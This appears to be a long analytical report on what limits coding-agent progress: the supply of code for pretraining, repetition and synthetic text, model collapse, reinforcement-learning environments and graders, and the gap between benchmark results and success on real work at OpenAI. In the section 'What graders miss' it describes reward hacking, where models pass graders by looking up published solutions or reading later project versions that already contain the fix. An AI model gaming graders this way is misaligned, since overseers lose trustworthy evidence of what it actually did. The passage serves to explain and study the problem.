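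Large companies evidently train on more code than The Stack v2 contains. In one experiment, Microsoft AI trained a model on about 20 trillion tokens, roughly half of them code. That much code is 11 times the size of The Stack v2, so the company must have collected far more code, repeated it many times, or both.

A finished program also shows little about how somebody wrote it. If a programmer fixes the web shop's double tax charge, the public record may contain the customer's complaint, the old code and the new code. It rarely includes the two hours spent reading the wrong files or the first fix that broke refunds, yet an agent has to learn to recover from such mistakes.

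In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) collected as much of this record as they could for NVIDIA. They used it in mid-training, a stage between pretraining and the final training of an agent.

| Material | Distinct tokens |
|---|---|
| Proposed changes that a project accepted, with the surrounding code and discussion | 217 billion |
| Whole projects whose files depend on one another | 104 billion |
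| Recorded runs of AI agents | 39 billion |
| Edit histories of files | 16 billion |
| Logs from building and testing software | 6.5 billion |

The first row comes from 12.1 million accepted code changes (pull requests), and much of it is unchanged code included as context for each edit. The Chinese developer of GLM-5 reported a similar number, roughly 10 million. The edit histories and logs, the closest data to a record of people's work, make up less than 0.1% of a 30-trillion-token training run.

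Companies hold a great deal of unpublished code, along with the internal discussions and test results that explain it. Some of it is for sale. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the AI company Magic, reports that Magic bought private codebases from other startups but used them only to test its models. Microsoft AI did not train on private customer data, except where users had opted in or an agreement covered it. Even if private code increased the usable supply tenfold, training sets growing 2.4-fold a year would absorb the increase in two years and eight months.

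### Repeating text

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text several times. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained one model with 8.7 billion parameters on 178 billion tokens of fresh text and another on 44 billion tokens repeated four times. The loss of the second model was only 0.5% higher. From about 400 training runs, they derived a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

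$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes (R = 3) are equivalent to one pass over 3.7 times as much distinct text, and 16 passes are equivalent to one pass over 10.5 times as much. No number of passes can raise this multiple above 16.

Under the formula, the repeated tokens in a four-pass run are worth 91% as much as fresh ones, but later measurements are less favourable. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of different sizes on repeated passes over the same billion tokens and compared the results with training on fresh text. A second pass was almost as good as new text, but over four passes the repeats were worth 81% as much as fresh tokens for a model with 59 million parameters and only 59% for one with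 a billion. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a small model to 4 for one with 2 billion parameters. Larger models learn more from each pass, and additional passes then lead them to memorise the text.

Microsoft AI saw what may be the same effect in much larger models. It compared two mixtures of training text, one of which drew 11.8% of its tokens from two science sources with many near-duplicates. Small models trained on this mixture were better at predicting unseen scientific text. But when Microsoft trained models with 23 billion active parameters (those used for each token) on 20 trillion tokens, the other mixture overtook it halfway through training. Microsoft's researchers suspect that the repetitive sources were the cause. Four passes may therefore harm the largest models more than the 2023 result suggests, but nobody has published a direct test at that scale.

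### Filtering, rewriting and learning more from each token

Better filtering has already raised the estimated stock, but it can't keep doing so at the same rate. Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment that got its best results by keeping only about 10% of a web collection. Once developers have found the best tenth, stricter filtering leaves them with less text to train on. Muennighoff and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly with noisy collections, so it would probably help less with code that has already been heavily cleaned.

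Developers can also have models write new training text. Arcee, an American company, trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, of which more than 8 trillion were synthetic, according to The Decoder. Most of the synthetic tokens were web pages that a model had rewritten, and about 800 billion were code, nearly as much as in The Stack v2. Rewriting puts the same facts in new words, which makes it harder for a model to memorise exact wording. However, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found that each additional token of paraphrased or repeated text helped less as they added more. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports further gains when the rewriting model learns to target what the model in training has not yet absorbed. Both studies used small models, with at most 2 billion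 parameters.

Microsoft AI used no synthetic text in pretraining, yet its model is competitive in coding with others of similar size. Developers can therefore still manage with human-written text alone when pretraining on around 30 trillion tokens.

Better training methods can also extract more from each token. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how well a model could perform with only 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. Their two main changes were to strengthen weight decay, a standard penalty that discourages memorisation, by up to 30-fold and to average the predictions of several separately trained models. Ordinary training would have needed about five times as much text to match the result. Running several models at once takes more compute, but a single small model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of the benefit. Xu, Wu and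 colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, also trained models to predict text from partly hidden input. They estimated that this was equivalent to having 1.3 times as much distinct text, and it also lowered the loss on code.

The next table converts these gains into time, assuming that they carry over to the largest models.

| Method | Equivalent increase in distinct text | Delay if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year | Delay if they grow 1.5-fold a year |
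|---|---|---|---|
| Four passes, formula of Muennighoff and colleagues | 3.7 times | 18 months | 39 months |
| Four passes, lowest value in Chai and Xiong | 2.8 times | 14 months | 30 months |
| Stronger weight decay and averaging, Kim and colleagues | 5.2 times | 23 months | 49 months |
| Partly hidden input, Xu and colleagues | 1.3 times | 4 months | 8 months |

The 300 trillion estimate already includes the gain from repetition, so only the last two rows could postpone the forecast date. Expecting them to do so assumes a lot, because Kim and colleagues worked mostly with 200 million tokens, 150,000 times fewer than Microsoft AI used. Their fitted curves do predict that the gain persists with more text.

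### Model collapse

Training on model-written text risks what researchers call model collapse, in which rare patterns disappear as models learn from other models' output. Suppose that an unusual but correct way of handling tax refunds appears once in every million human-written functions. A random sample of a million functions will contain no example of it 37% of the time. A model trained on a sample without it will probably never produce it, and a second model trained only on the first one's output would then have no way to learn it.

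Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2023 by training successive models on the output of earlier ones. The models lost information about the original human text, and their output became more uniform and less realistic, according to a summary by Villalobos and colleagues. Shumailov's team also reported that keeping human text in the training data reduces the problem, and several later teams, including one led by Matthias Gerstgrasser in 2024, found the same.

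A simple calculation shows why it helps to mix human text with model output. Suppose each generation of models reproduces rare patterns only 90% as often as they occurred in its training text. If each generation learns only from the previous one's output, rare patterns fall to 12% of their original frequency after 20 generations. If half of every training set is human text, their frequency in the training text never falls below 91% of the original. If only a tenth is human text, it settles at about 53%, because the human text adds rare patterns back in each generation.

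The same reasoning applies to a web where AI writes much of the new code, because that code adds to the old human code instead of replacing it. The Stack v2, for example, draws on a copy of Software Heritage from September 2023. People also tend to discard programs that don't run before publishing their code. This removes many of the models' errors but does not restore variety, because many working programs can solve a problem in the same way.

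Developers try to keep machine-written text out of their training data. Microsoft AI removes AI-generated content from its sources, and DeepSeek filters out mass-produced web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse. Collapse is therefore unlikely to make future models worse than present ones. A more realistic concern is that the supply of new human-written code will grow more slowly, especially for recent programming tools that older code does not cover.

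### Whether scarce text still limits coding ability

Much of the recent progress in coding did not depend on more human-written text. Models' time horizons grew quickly while OpenAI's pretraining loss was flat, and each attempt a model makes during reinforcement learning produces new training material.

Singhal and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained versions of a model as agents, with and without 100 billion tokens of mid-training, and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects. The model solved 59.7% of the problems without mid-training, 60.5% after mid-training on human material alone, and 63.5% when the mixture also included recorded runs of AI agents. The recorded runs made up about a tenth of the mixture but accounted for most of the gain. However, the experiment used one fairly small model, and the human material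 helped it in other ways, such as keeping track of changes to a file.

More text also seems to make little difference to how well current models predict unfamiliar code. Magic tested four openly available models, trained on between 15.5 trillion and 33 trillion tokens, on the private codebases it had bought. The models' losses ranged only from 0.202 to 0.206 bits per byte, though they differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the text. Magic's own model reached 0.194 with a sixth of the compute of the largest of the four, which shows that better methods could still lower the loss.

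Developers could also get more from the text they have by training larger models on it. Microsoft AI estimates that training is most efficient at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but it typically trains its main models on 500 to 1,000 because smaller models are cheaper to run. At the lower ratio, it could train a model several times larger on the same 30 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that enlarging models on a fixed stock of 300 trillion tokens could deliver the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute before progress levelled off. For some years, a shortage of text would therefore mainly make models more expensive to run.

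Text could become a limit again if pretraining resumes its old pace. A hundredfold increase in compute, the size of a past GPT generation, requires about ten times as much text if model size and text grow equally. Ten times DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens is slightly more than the estimated stock. One more such increase is therefore possible with known methods, but a second would depend on synthetic text or on gains in data efficiency that researchers have so far shown only in small models. A shortage of text would slow the part of coding progress that comes from pretraining, though probably not before the end of the decade. Reinforcement learning could continue without new human text, but only while developers can supply suitable tasks and reliable ways to grade them.

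## The supply of long tasks that can be graded

Developers can now produce thousands of short coding tasks for reinforcement learning, each with a program that grades the result. Tasks that take an agent days cost more to make, attempt and check, and some qualities of good software are hard to grade however long the task is. A shortage of long tasks that can be graded would slow progress on long projects first.

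### How an agent learns from its attempts

A training environment packages a task with the software it runs in and a grader. For the web shop, it would contain the project with the double tax charge still in it, the customer's complaint, and tests that the agent cannot see. One round of training works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task many times, each time in a fresh copy of the project.
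2. The grader runs the hidden tests on each result and gives a score of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If 8 of 32 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each passing attempt counts as +0.75 and each failing one as −0.25.
4. The program adjusts the model to make everything it wrote in the passing attempts more probable, and everything it wrote in the failing ones less probable.

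Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMidas*, used this procedure, with 32 attempts per task, to train a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

If every attempt at a task gets the same score, the model has no differences to learn from. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, report that developers want a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Harder tasks need more attempts to produce a success. At a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is 48% in 32 attempts and 92% in 128.

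### Why long tasks teach less per hour

Suppose a developer has 1,000 agent-hours to spend, totaled across all agents running in parallel. The next table compares attempts that take an agent 10 minutes with attempts that take 40 hours.

| | 10-minute attempts | 40-hour attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Graded outcomes per 1,000 agent-hours | 6,000 | 25 |
| Tasks covered, at 32 attempts each | 187 | less than 1 |
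| Agent-hours for one update based on 32 tasks | 171 | 40,960 |
| Shortest time for 70 updates in a row | 12 hours | 117 days |

The first column is close to what researchers do now. *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives runtime figures for one training run that imply 9,600 graded attempts in about 1,000 agent-hours, or six minutes each. Developers can shorten the wait in the last row by starting new attempts before an update is complete, but those attempts come from an outdated version of the model. Agents may also finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in much less time. An agent ten times as fast would produce 250 outcomes instead of 25, still far fewer than 6,000.

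An agent also learns less from the outcome of a long attempt. The agents in that training run took about 47 actions per attempt, and an agent that works for days may take thousands. Training on one final score gives every action in an attempt the same credit, even though, as Cui and colleagues point out, a successful attempt may include useless actions, and an agent that failed may have found the bug and fixed half of it.

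Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, calculated how quickly the learning signal fades. Suppose that a task has n subproblems, that an agent solves each with probability p, and that it scores only if it solves them all. The ratio of signal to noise in an update is then proportional to p^(n/2). Averaging over more attempts improves this ratio only with the square root of their number, so the number of attempts needed for an equally clear update grows as

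$$\text{attempts needed} \propto \left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{n}$$

If p is 0.9, going from 50 subproblems to 100 multiplies the attempts needed by 194.

Low success rates alone need not stop progress, because p rises as models improve, and tasks that once gave no training signal begin to give one. Under Ord's half-life model, an agent succeeds at least 2% of the time on tasks up to 5.6 times as long as its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, that would include tasks that take a person up to about 68 hours. The range of tasks that an agent can learn from therefore grows along with its horizon.

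Cost is a more serious limit. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the startup Mechanize that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. If that figure applied to one-hour attempts, and cost grew in proportion to length, a task with 40-hour attempts would cost $96,000, and 10,000 such tasks would cost nearly $1 billion. Anthropic spent an estimated $5.93 billion or more on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A large developer could therefore afford one such set of tasks, but it could not make the tasks ten times longer every year, to match the growth in time horizons, unless attempts became cheaper at a similar rate.

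### How developers make environments

The most obvious source of tasks is the history of existing projects, because the record of a bug fix often includes tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents to process 6 million proposed changes from 5,200 projects, which produced 100,000 verified tasks, or one for every 60 changes. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 environments made from real problems in nine programming languages. Companies that sell training data also buy private code for this purpose, according to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*.

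Researchers can also create tasks by deliberately breaking working code. SWE-smith, a method that Ye and colleagues describe, generates changes that make a project's existing tests fail, and the agent has to repair the damage. This method needs no record of past bugs, but it can only use behaviour that already has tests.

Ye and colleagues avoid that restriction by having agents write the tests too. One agent removes a feature from a working project and describes what the feature did. Another runs the original code, records its behaviour and turns the record into hidden tests. The method produced 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 projects. *RepoFactory*, the pipeline in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), removes the whole project, and the agent has to rebuild it from a description. Before that, other agents revise the project to make the job larger and its parts more interdependent.

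| Source | Tasks | How people or agents made them | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 100,000 | from past changes to projects | not given |
| *GLM-5* | over 10,000 | from reported problems and their fixes | not given |
| Ye and colleagues | 5,545 | by removing a feature | 142 changed lines |
| *From Repositories to Training Environments* | 10,159 | by removing the whole project | 4,200 lines of code |

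There are therefore thousands of large tasks, but only of a particular kind. The whole-project tasks come from Python programs with fewer than 40,000 lines, no graphical interface and no need for outside services. Bun, which agents translated in 11 days, had 13 times that many lines.

When no project history covers a type of work, developers hire people to write tasks and grading criteria. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software. They said managing experts and checking their work was harder than finding them. One problem was making sure contractors did not have a language model do the job.

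Quality control is hardest for the tasks that agents most need. Ye and colleagues kept only tasks on which a strong model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, because a task that it always fails may be very hard or broken. This filter removes the tasks just beyond the model's ability along with the faulty ones. A developer can check such a task by having a person solve it without seeing the answer, but for a 40-hour task that takes a working week. Automatic methods can lose many tasks, as *RepoFactory* shows. A strong model attempted each of its 10,159 tasks five times, and only 55% of them yielded an attempt good enough to use in training. The rate of complete success fell from 23% in the fifth of tasks with the smallest scope to 13% in the fifth with the largest.

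Money does not seem to be the main obstacle yet. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. OpenAI forecast spending $500 million on training data in 2026 and less in later years, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*. Citing The Information, 茄子 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* that Mercor, a large data vendor, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models, and paid about two thirds of it to contractors. The six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, but this covers much more than environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

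These sums are small compared with the cost of compute. Mercor's revenue from all AI developers in those six months was less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone spent on compute for training, research and internal use. Developers could afford several times as many tasks if they could find enough good ones.

### What graders miss

Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, so the grader limits what an agent can learn. Sometimes a model earns a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that looked up a published solution or read a later version of the project that already contained the fix. They said the most important quality of an environment was resistance to reward hacking, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

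Reward hacking does more damage on hard tasks. Suppose an agent finds a way to pass the grader without solving the task in 1% of its attempts, however hard the task is. If it solves the task in half of its attempts, about 2% of the passing attempts are hacks. If it solves the task in only 1% of its attempts, half of the passing attempts are hacks, and training reinforces the hack as much as the real solution. Long tasks are usually harder, so they need more reliable graders than short ones, but that reliability is difficult to achieve because there is more behaviour to check.

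Ye and colleagues measured how much unreliable environments harm training. To check their own tasks, they required the starting project to fail the tests twice and the original code to pass them four times. An agent then searched for leaked answers, and another reviewed four attempts per task to see whether the tests had judged them correctly. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same model on about 8,000 tasks that had not gone through these checks. The next table gives the results on DeepSWE, a separate set of software repair tasks.

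| Training tasks | Share of DeepSWE solved |
|---|---|
| None | 10.0% |
| About 8,000 unchecked | 17.1% |
| 1,000 checked | 17.6% |
| 3,000 checked | 19.1% |
| 5,545 checked | 21.7% |

Training on a thousand checked tasks improved the model about as much as training on eight thousand unchecked ones. The experiment cannot show how much of the difference came from reward hacking, because the checks also removed unstable software and tasks of unsuitable difficulty. But it does show that the number of environments is a poor measure of the supply of useful tasks.

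The same weakness affects benchmarks that researchers use to measure progress. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, cites evidence that a substantial share of reported solutions to SWE-bench problems are due to weak tests or to answers that leaked into training data.

Even a test that nobody can cheat misses much of what makes code good. An agent might fix the web shop's tax calculation in one place, or copy the corrected formula into nine files. Both versions pass, so training does not favour the first, even though the second will need nine edits instead of one when tax law next changes. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the same tests while some make better design trade-offs. Longer tasks could expose part of the difference, because an agent that writes bad code has to work with it later. The rest may appear only after other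 people have maintained the code for months.

### Grading progress and quality

Developers can get more from each long attempt by scoring it along the way. Cui and colleagues rerun the tests on a second copy of the project after every change. An action earns credit if it makes a failing test pass and loses credit if it breaks something that worked, so an agent gains nothing by breaking code and repairing it. Opening a file that the solution needs also earns a little credit. The extra testing added about two seconds to an average attempt, because it ran while the agent was working.

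On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 53.6% of problems before training, 58.2% after standard training, which gives only a final score, and 63.8% after training with intermediate scores. The same method without intermediate scores reached 59.4%, so the scores themselves added about 4.4 points. On a test of building whole projects, the model's score rose from 25.7 to 28.0 with standard training and to 33.1 with intermediate scores. Giving the intermediate scores too much weight made results worse, possibly because it discouraged the agent from exploring.

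Fu and colleagues found something similar on very hard mathematics problems. The model didn't improve when trained on final scores, because it almost never succeeded, but it did improve when it got credit for reaching intermediate results. Their method takes those intermediate results from a worked solution, so it suits rebuilding a known program better than designing a new one, which has no solution yet.

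A language model can grade qualities that tests miss by checking the work against written criteria, such as whether a change repeats code or follows the project's conventions. SWE-TRACE, one of the methods Cui and colleagues compared, combines such a score with the tests. It reached 60.5% on SWE-bench Verified, better than the final test score alone but worse than test-based intermediate scores. SWE-bench counts only passing tests, so this comparison cannot show whether the code became better designed.

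Written criteria can also be wrong. ChinaTalk notes that the first version of an environment may have a rubric that rewards the wrong behaviour. Chen and colleagues warn of a less visible problem, which is that training and evaluation signals may rest on the same assumptions about what counts as progress. If a model learned to get high ratings from one AI reviewer, a similar reviewer might rate it highly for the same reason.

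Deployed products are another source of judgments. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can build training tasks from its users' data, according to Barber and Denain. A user who undoes an agent's change, or returns a month later because it caused trouble, provides information that no test contained. But reinforcement learning compares many attempts at the same task, and a user normally sees only one. Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this objection in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. He argues that even when a person's recorded way of doing a job looks good, it is hard to know whether a different way would have turned out well or badly.

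### Whether short practice prepares agents for long work

Developers would need fewer long tasks if the skills that agents learn on short ones carried over. Experiments with small models suggest that these skills carry over only to somewhat longer tasks. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to complete every four-step workflow in a test. It completed 5 of 20 workflows with eight steps and none of 20 with sixteen. A model of the same size trained on sixteen-step workflows completed 17 of 20.

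In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) got around this by gradually lengthening the tasks. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems chained together so that each used the answer to the previous one.

| Training | Success on chains of two | Success on chains of five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 3.6% |
| Gradually, up to chains of four | not given | 9.2% |
| Gradually, up to chains of five | 59% | 9.8% |

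Training on single problems raised success on chains of two to only 39% and did not help with longer chains. Training only on chains of five did not help either, because the model succeeded too rarely to learn. But training on chains of up to four more than doubled success on chains of five, so the model succeeded often enough to learn when it moved on to those. Developers may therefore need some tasks at every length, but not many of the longest.

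Ye and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in real software. The median solution to their training tasks changed only 142 lines, yet training also helped on ProgramBench, in which agents build whole programs. The share of programs that passed at least 95% of their tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%, though most still fell short. Their model was far more capable than the ones in the two small experiments, which may be why more of what it learned carried over to larger tasks.

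### From checkable to uncheckable work

It is harder to tell whether practice on tasks with tests improves work on tasks without them. The best evidence that it does is indirect. Ye and colleagues found that training raised scores on all five outside benchmarks they tried, which included code translation and command-line work as well as repairs. Training also changed how the agent worked. It made 40 searches or file reads before its first edit instead of 27, and ran more varied checks after its last edit. When it wrote and ran its own checks, it passed 4.2 percentage points more often. Careful reading and self-checking should also help on tasks that have no grader.

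However, all five of those benchmarks use automatic graders, so they show transfer only between kinds of checkable work. The amount of transfer also varies. The model trained on *RepoFactory*'s tasks gained 22.6 points on building whole projects but an average of only 4.9 on four other coding benchmarks. It learned by imitating a stronger model's successful attempts, not by reinforcement learning, which may partly explain the difference.

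Several people who supply training data expect little transfer. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane of the data company Scale AI acknowledged some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations". Ho argues that most work depends too much on its context to fit into a gradable environment, and expects developers to spend more than $100 billion collecting data for specific skills. Both men sell such data, so they have an interest in this conclusion. Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher, also thinks that models are becoming more specialised, but he is only about 40% confident. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, which fits their view but does not rule out slower gains elsewhere.

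Partial transfer would make coding progress uneven. Agents could keep improving quickly at repairs, translations and rebuilding known programs, where results can be checked against existing software. Improvement in their judgment about design and what to build would depend more on how fast developers could collect reliable human assessments.

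## The gap between benchmark tasks and real software work

Coding agents succeed less often on the work people give them than benchmark scores suggest. In October 2026, agents at OpenAI finished fewer than half of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, while one extrapolation from benchmarks implied 80% success on tasks of about nine hours. It is less clear whether success on real work is also improving more slowly, because the data cover only a few months and researchers may have changed what they delegated. A company with better agents may still produce little extra software if its staff can't review the additional code quickly enough.

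### How often agents succeed at OpenAI

*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often coding agents completed OpenAI researchers' tasks without human help. It groups the tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Estimated human working time | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
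| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI described its method in September in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, wherever it could find evidence of the real outcome. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome remained uncertain and sorted the rest by the estimated time a person would need. It had updated this method by November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

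Leaving out uncertain outcomes could make agents look better than they are. Suppose the classifier can determine the outcome of 80 of 100 tasks, and 46% of those 80 succeeded. If the other 20 all failed, the true success rate would be 37%. An AI classifier can also mistake a failure for a success. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which covers a test of AI on freelance projects, describes a fake 3D image by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D project and inspecting the shapes, and an AI judge that struggles with the software would not do that.

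Success varied more with the kind of task than with its length. The next table covers 1 August to 18 October. The figures for technical questions and training environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

| Task | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
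| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Monitoring a training run probably involves looking for familiar signs of trouble, while inference and serving code has to run efficiently inside a large existing system. The low figure for environments also matters for the supply of practice tasks, because agents cannot yet build most environments without supervision.

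Counting only the tasks that agents complete without help is a strict standard. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, so including those tasks more than doubles the number of successes. Some interventions may have corrected the agent, while others may have supplied information the researcher had forgotten to mention.

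In the same September report, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the low success rates, because an agent can finish some tasks that take days and still fail at most tasks that take half a day.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmark trend

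In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam argued from such data that benchmark-based forecasts are badly wrong. He put the 80% time horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, basing the Google figure on a similar chart the company released with Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam compared these figures with horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points. For newer models, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. He also found that OpenAI's real 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. He concluded that benchmarks overstate both what agents can do now and how quickly they are improving.

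OpenAI's published averages allow a rough check of Naam's 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If the tasks in each range were close to its geometric midpoint in length, agents succeeded on 46% of 2.8-hour tasks and 35% of 5.7-hour tasks. Fitting METR's logistic curve to those two points gives a 50% horizon of 2 hours 13 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Naam got the same 80% horizon, although he had first raised OpenAI's success rates to allow for unclear or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. The agreement is partly luck, because an 80% horizon estimated from such long tasks is very uncertain.

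### How large the gap is

Part of the 33-fold gap comes from the extrapolation. The highest measured 80% horizon on Naam's version of METR's chart is four hours, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is still 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, even though OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October.

The human times may also assume different levels of skill. METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a specialist, a task it rates at 16 minutes might take METR's programmers as long as 160 minutes. The gap would then shrink from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, or about six months of progress at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months. But a specialist's usual advantage may be much smaller than tenfold.

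Unclear requests explain less of the gap. A researcher might ask an agent to make a program faster without specifying how much accuracy it can give up, whereas benchmark tasks come with complete instructions. Even if a fifth of the tasks at OpenAI were impossible to complete as requested, the curve through the October figures would have an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for the remaining tasks, less than three times the original 16 minutes. Naam's own adjustments for such problems did not change his conclusions much either.

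A stricter standard of success could account for more of the gap. In an experiment METR reported in March 2026, maintainers of open-source projects reviewed AI-written code changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, and would have rejected about half of them. This shows that passing tests is a much lower standard than a maintainer's approval. It doesn't show that the agents, which dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, were incapable of acceptable work, because they had no chance to revise their changes after a review, which human contributors normally get.

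At that rejection rate, an agent that passes the tests on 80% of its tasks produces an acceptable change on only about 40%. METR's success curve for Claude Opus 4.6 is so flat that success falls from 80% to 40% only when tasks become about 20 times as long. Judging the same work by a stricter standard could therefore produce a gap almost as large as Naam's. OpenAI's classifier may not have applied a maintainer's standard, so the true effect could be smaller.

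Together, these differences could explain the whole gap even if METR's measurements are correct. Naam's practical point would still hold, because a company that delegates a task needs work it can use. METR's horizon describes success on well-specified, automatically graded tasks, so it is a poor guide to how long an agent can work unattended on an ordinary request.

### Whether real work is improving more slowly

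Progress could continue despite a constant gap. METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, argued that even if its measurements were off by a factor of 10, the trend would lead within a decade to agents that independently do a large share of software tasks lasting days or weeks. If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap delays each milestone by about 18 months. Naam accepts this arithmetic and notes that even a 100-fold gap is only seven doublings, but he makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening.

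The same two-point calculation for March gives this comparison:

| Horizon at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index rose by 16.4 points a year, according to iXBT's article. At five points per doubling, the 80% horizon (the length of task that models complete 80% of the time) should have doubled every 3.7 months. It grew far more slowly, as Naam argues, but the 50% horizon doubled in five months, not much slower than the benchmark trend.

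The 80% estimates are also less reliable, because they depend on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. If agents had completed 50% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the calculated 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes instead of 16, and its doubling time since March would have been less than five months. Naam used OpenAI's month-by-month data, but his comparison covers only June to October, and a few months of noisy estimates cannot establish a long-term rate. Google's chart covers a single period, so it provides no evidence about growth.

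Changes in which tasks researchers delegate could distort the trend in agents' success rates in either direction. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026) explains that OpenAI's update has this problem, because better models and better choices about what to delegate could both have raised success rates. Suppose researchers delegate equal numbers of monitoring and inference-coding tasks, which agents complete 79% and 25% of the time, respectively. The average success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to four fifths of the tasks, the average rises to 68% even if the agents don't improve.

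Changes in the work people give agents may have affected the agents' success rates. OpenAI's September report found that people were using agents notably more for technical help and monitoring, which had the highest success rates in the later data. Monitoring can take a person many hours without being difficult, so more of it could raise success rates even on long tasks. But the report also found that researchers were delegating more complex work, which would lower success rates and hide some of the agents' improvement.

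The data therefore support Naam's claim about the present gap better than his claim about growth. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose 2.7-fold in seven months, which would be hard to reconcile with a general plateau unless most of the increase came from easier tasks. More plausibly, agents are getting better at long tasks but still failing a persistent share of short ones, which would flatten the success curve and slow the growth of the 80% horizon.

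### Tasks that depend on judgment

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every METR task, which limits how open-ended the task can be. Agents don't have to coordinate or compete with others, they rarely have to conserve a limited resource, and few tasks have severe consequences for a single mistake. Lee adds that real goals can change during a project, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

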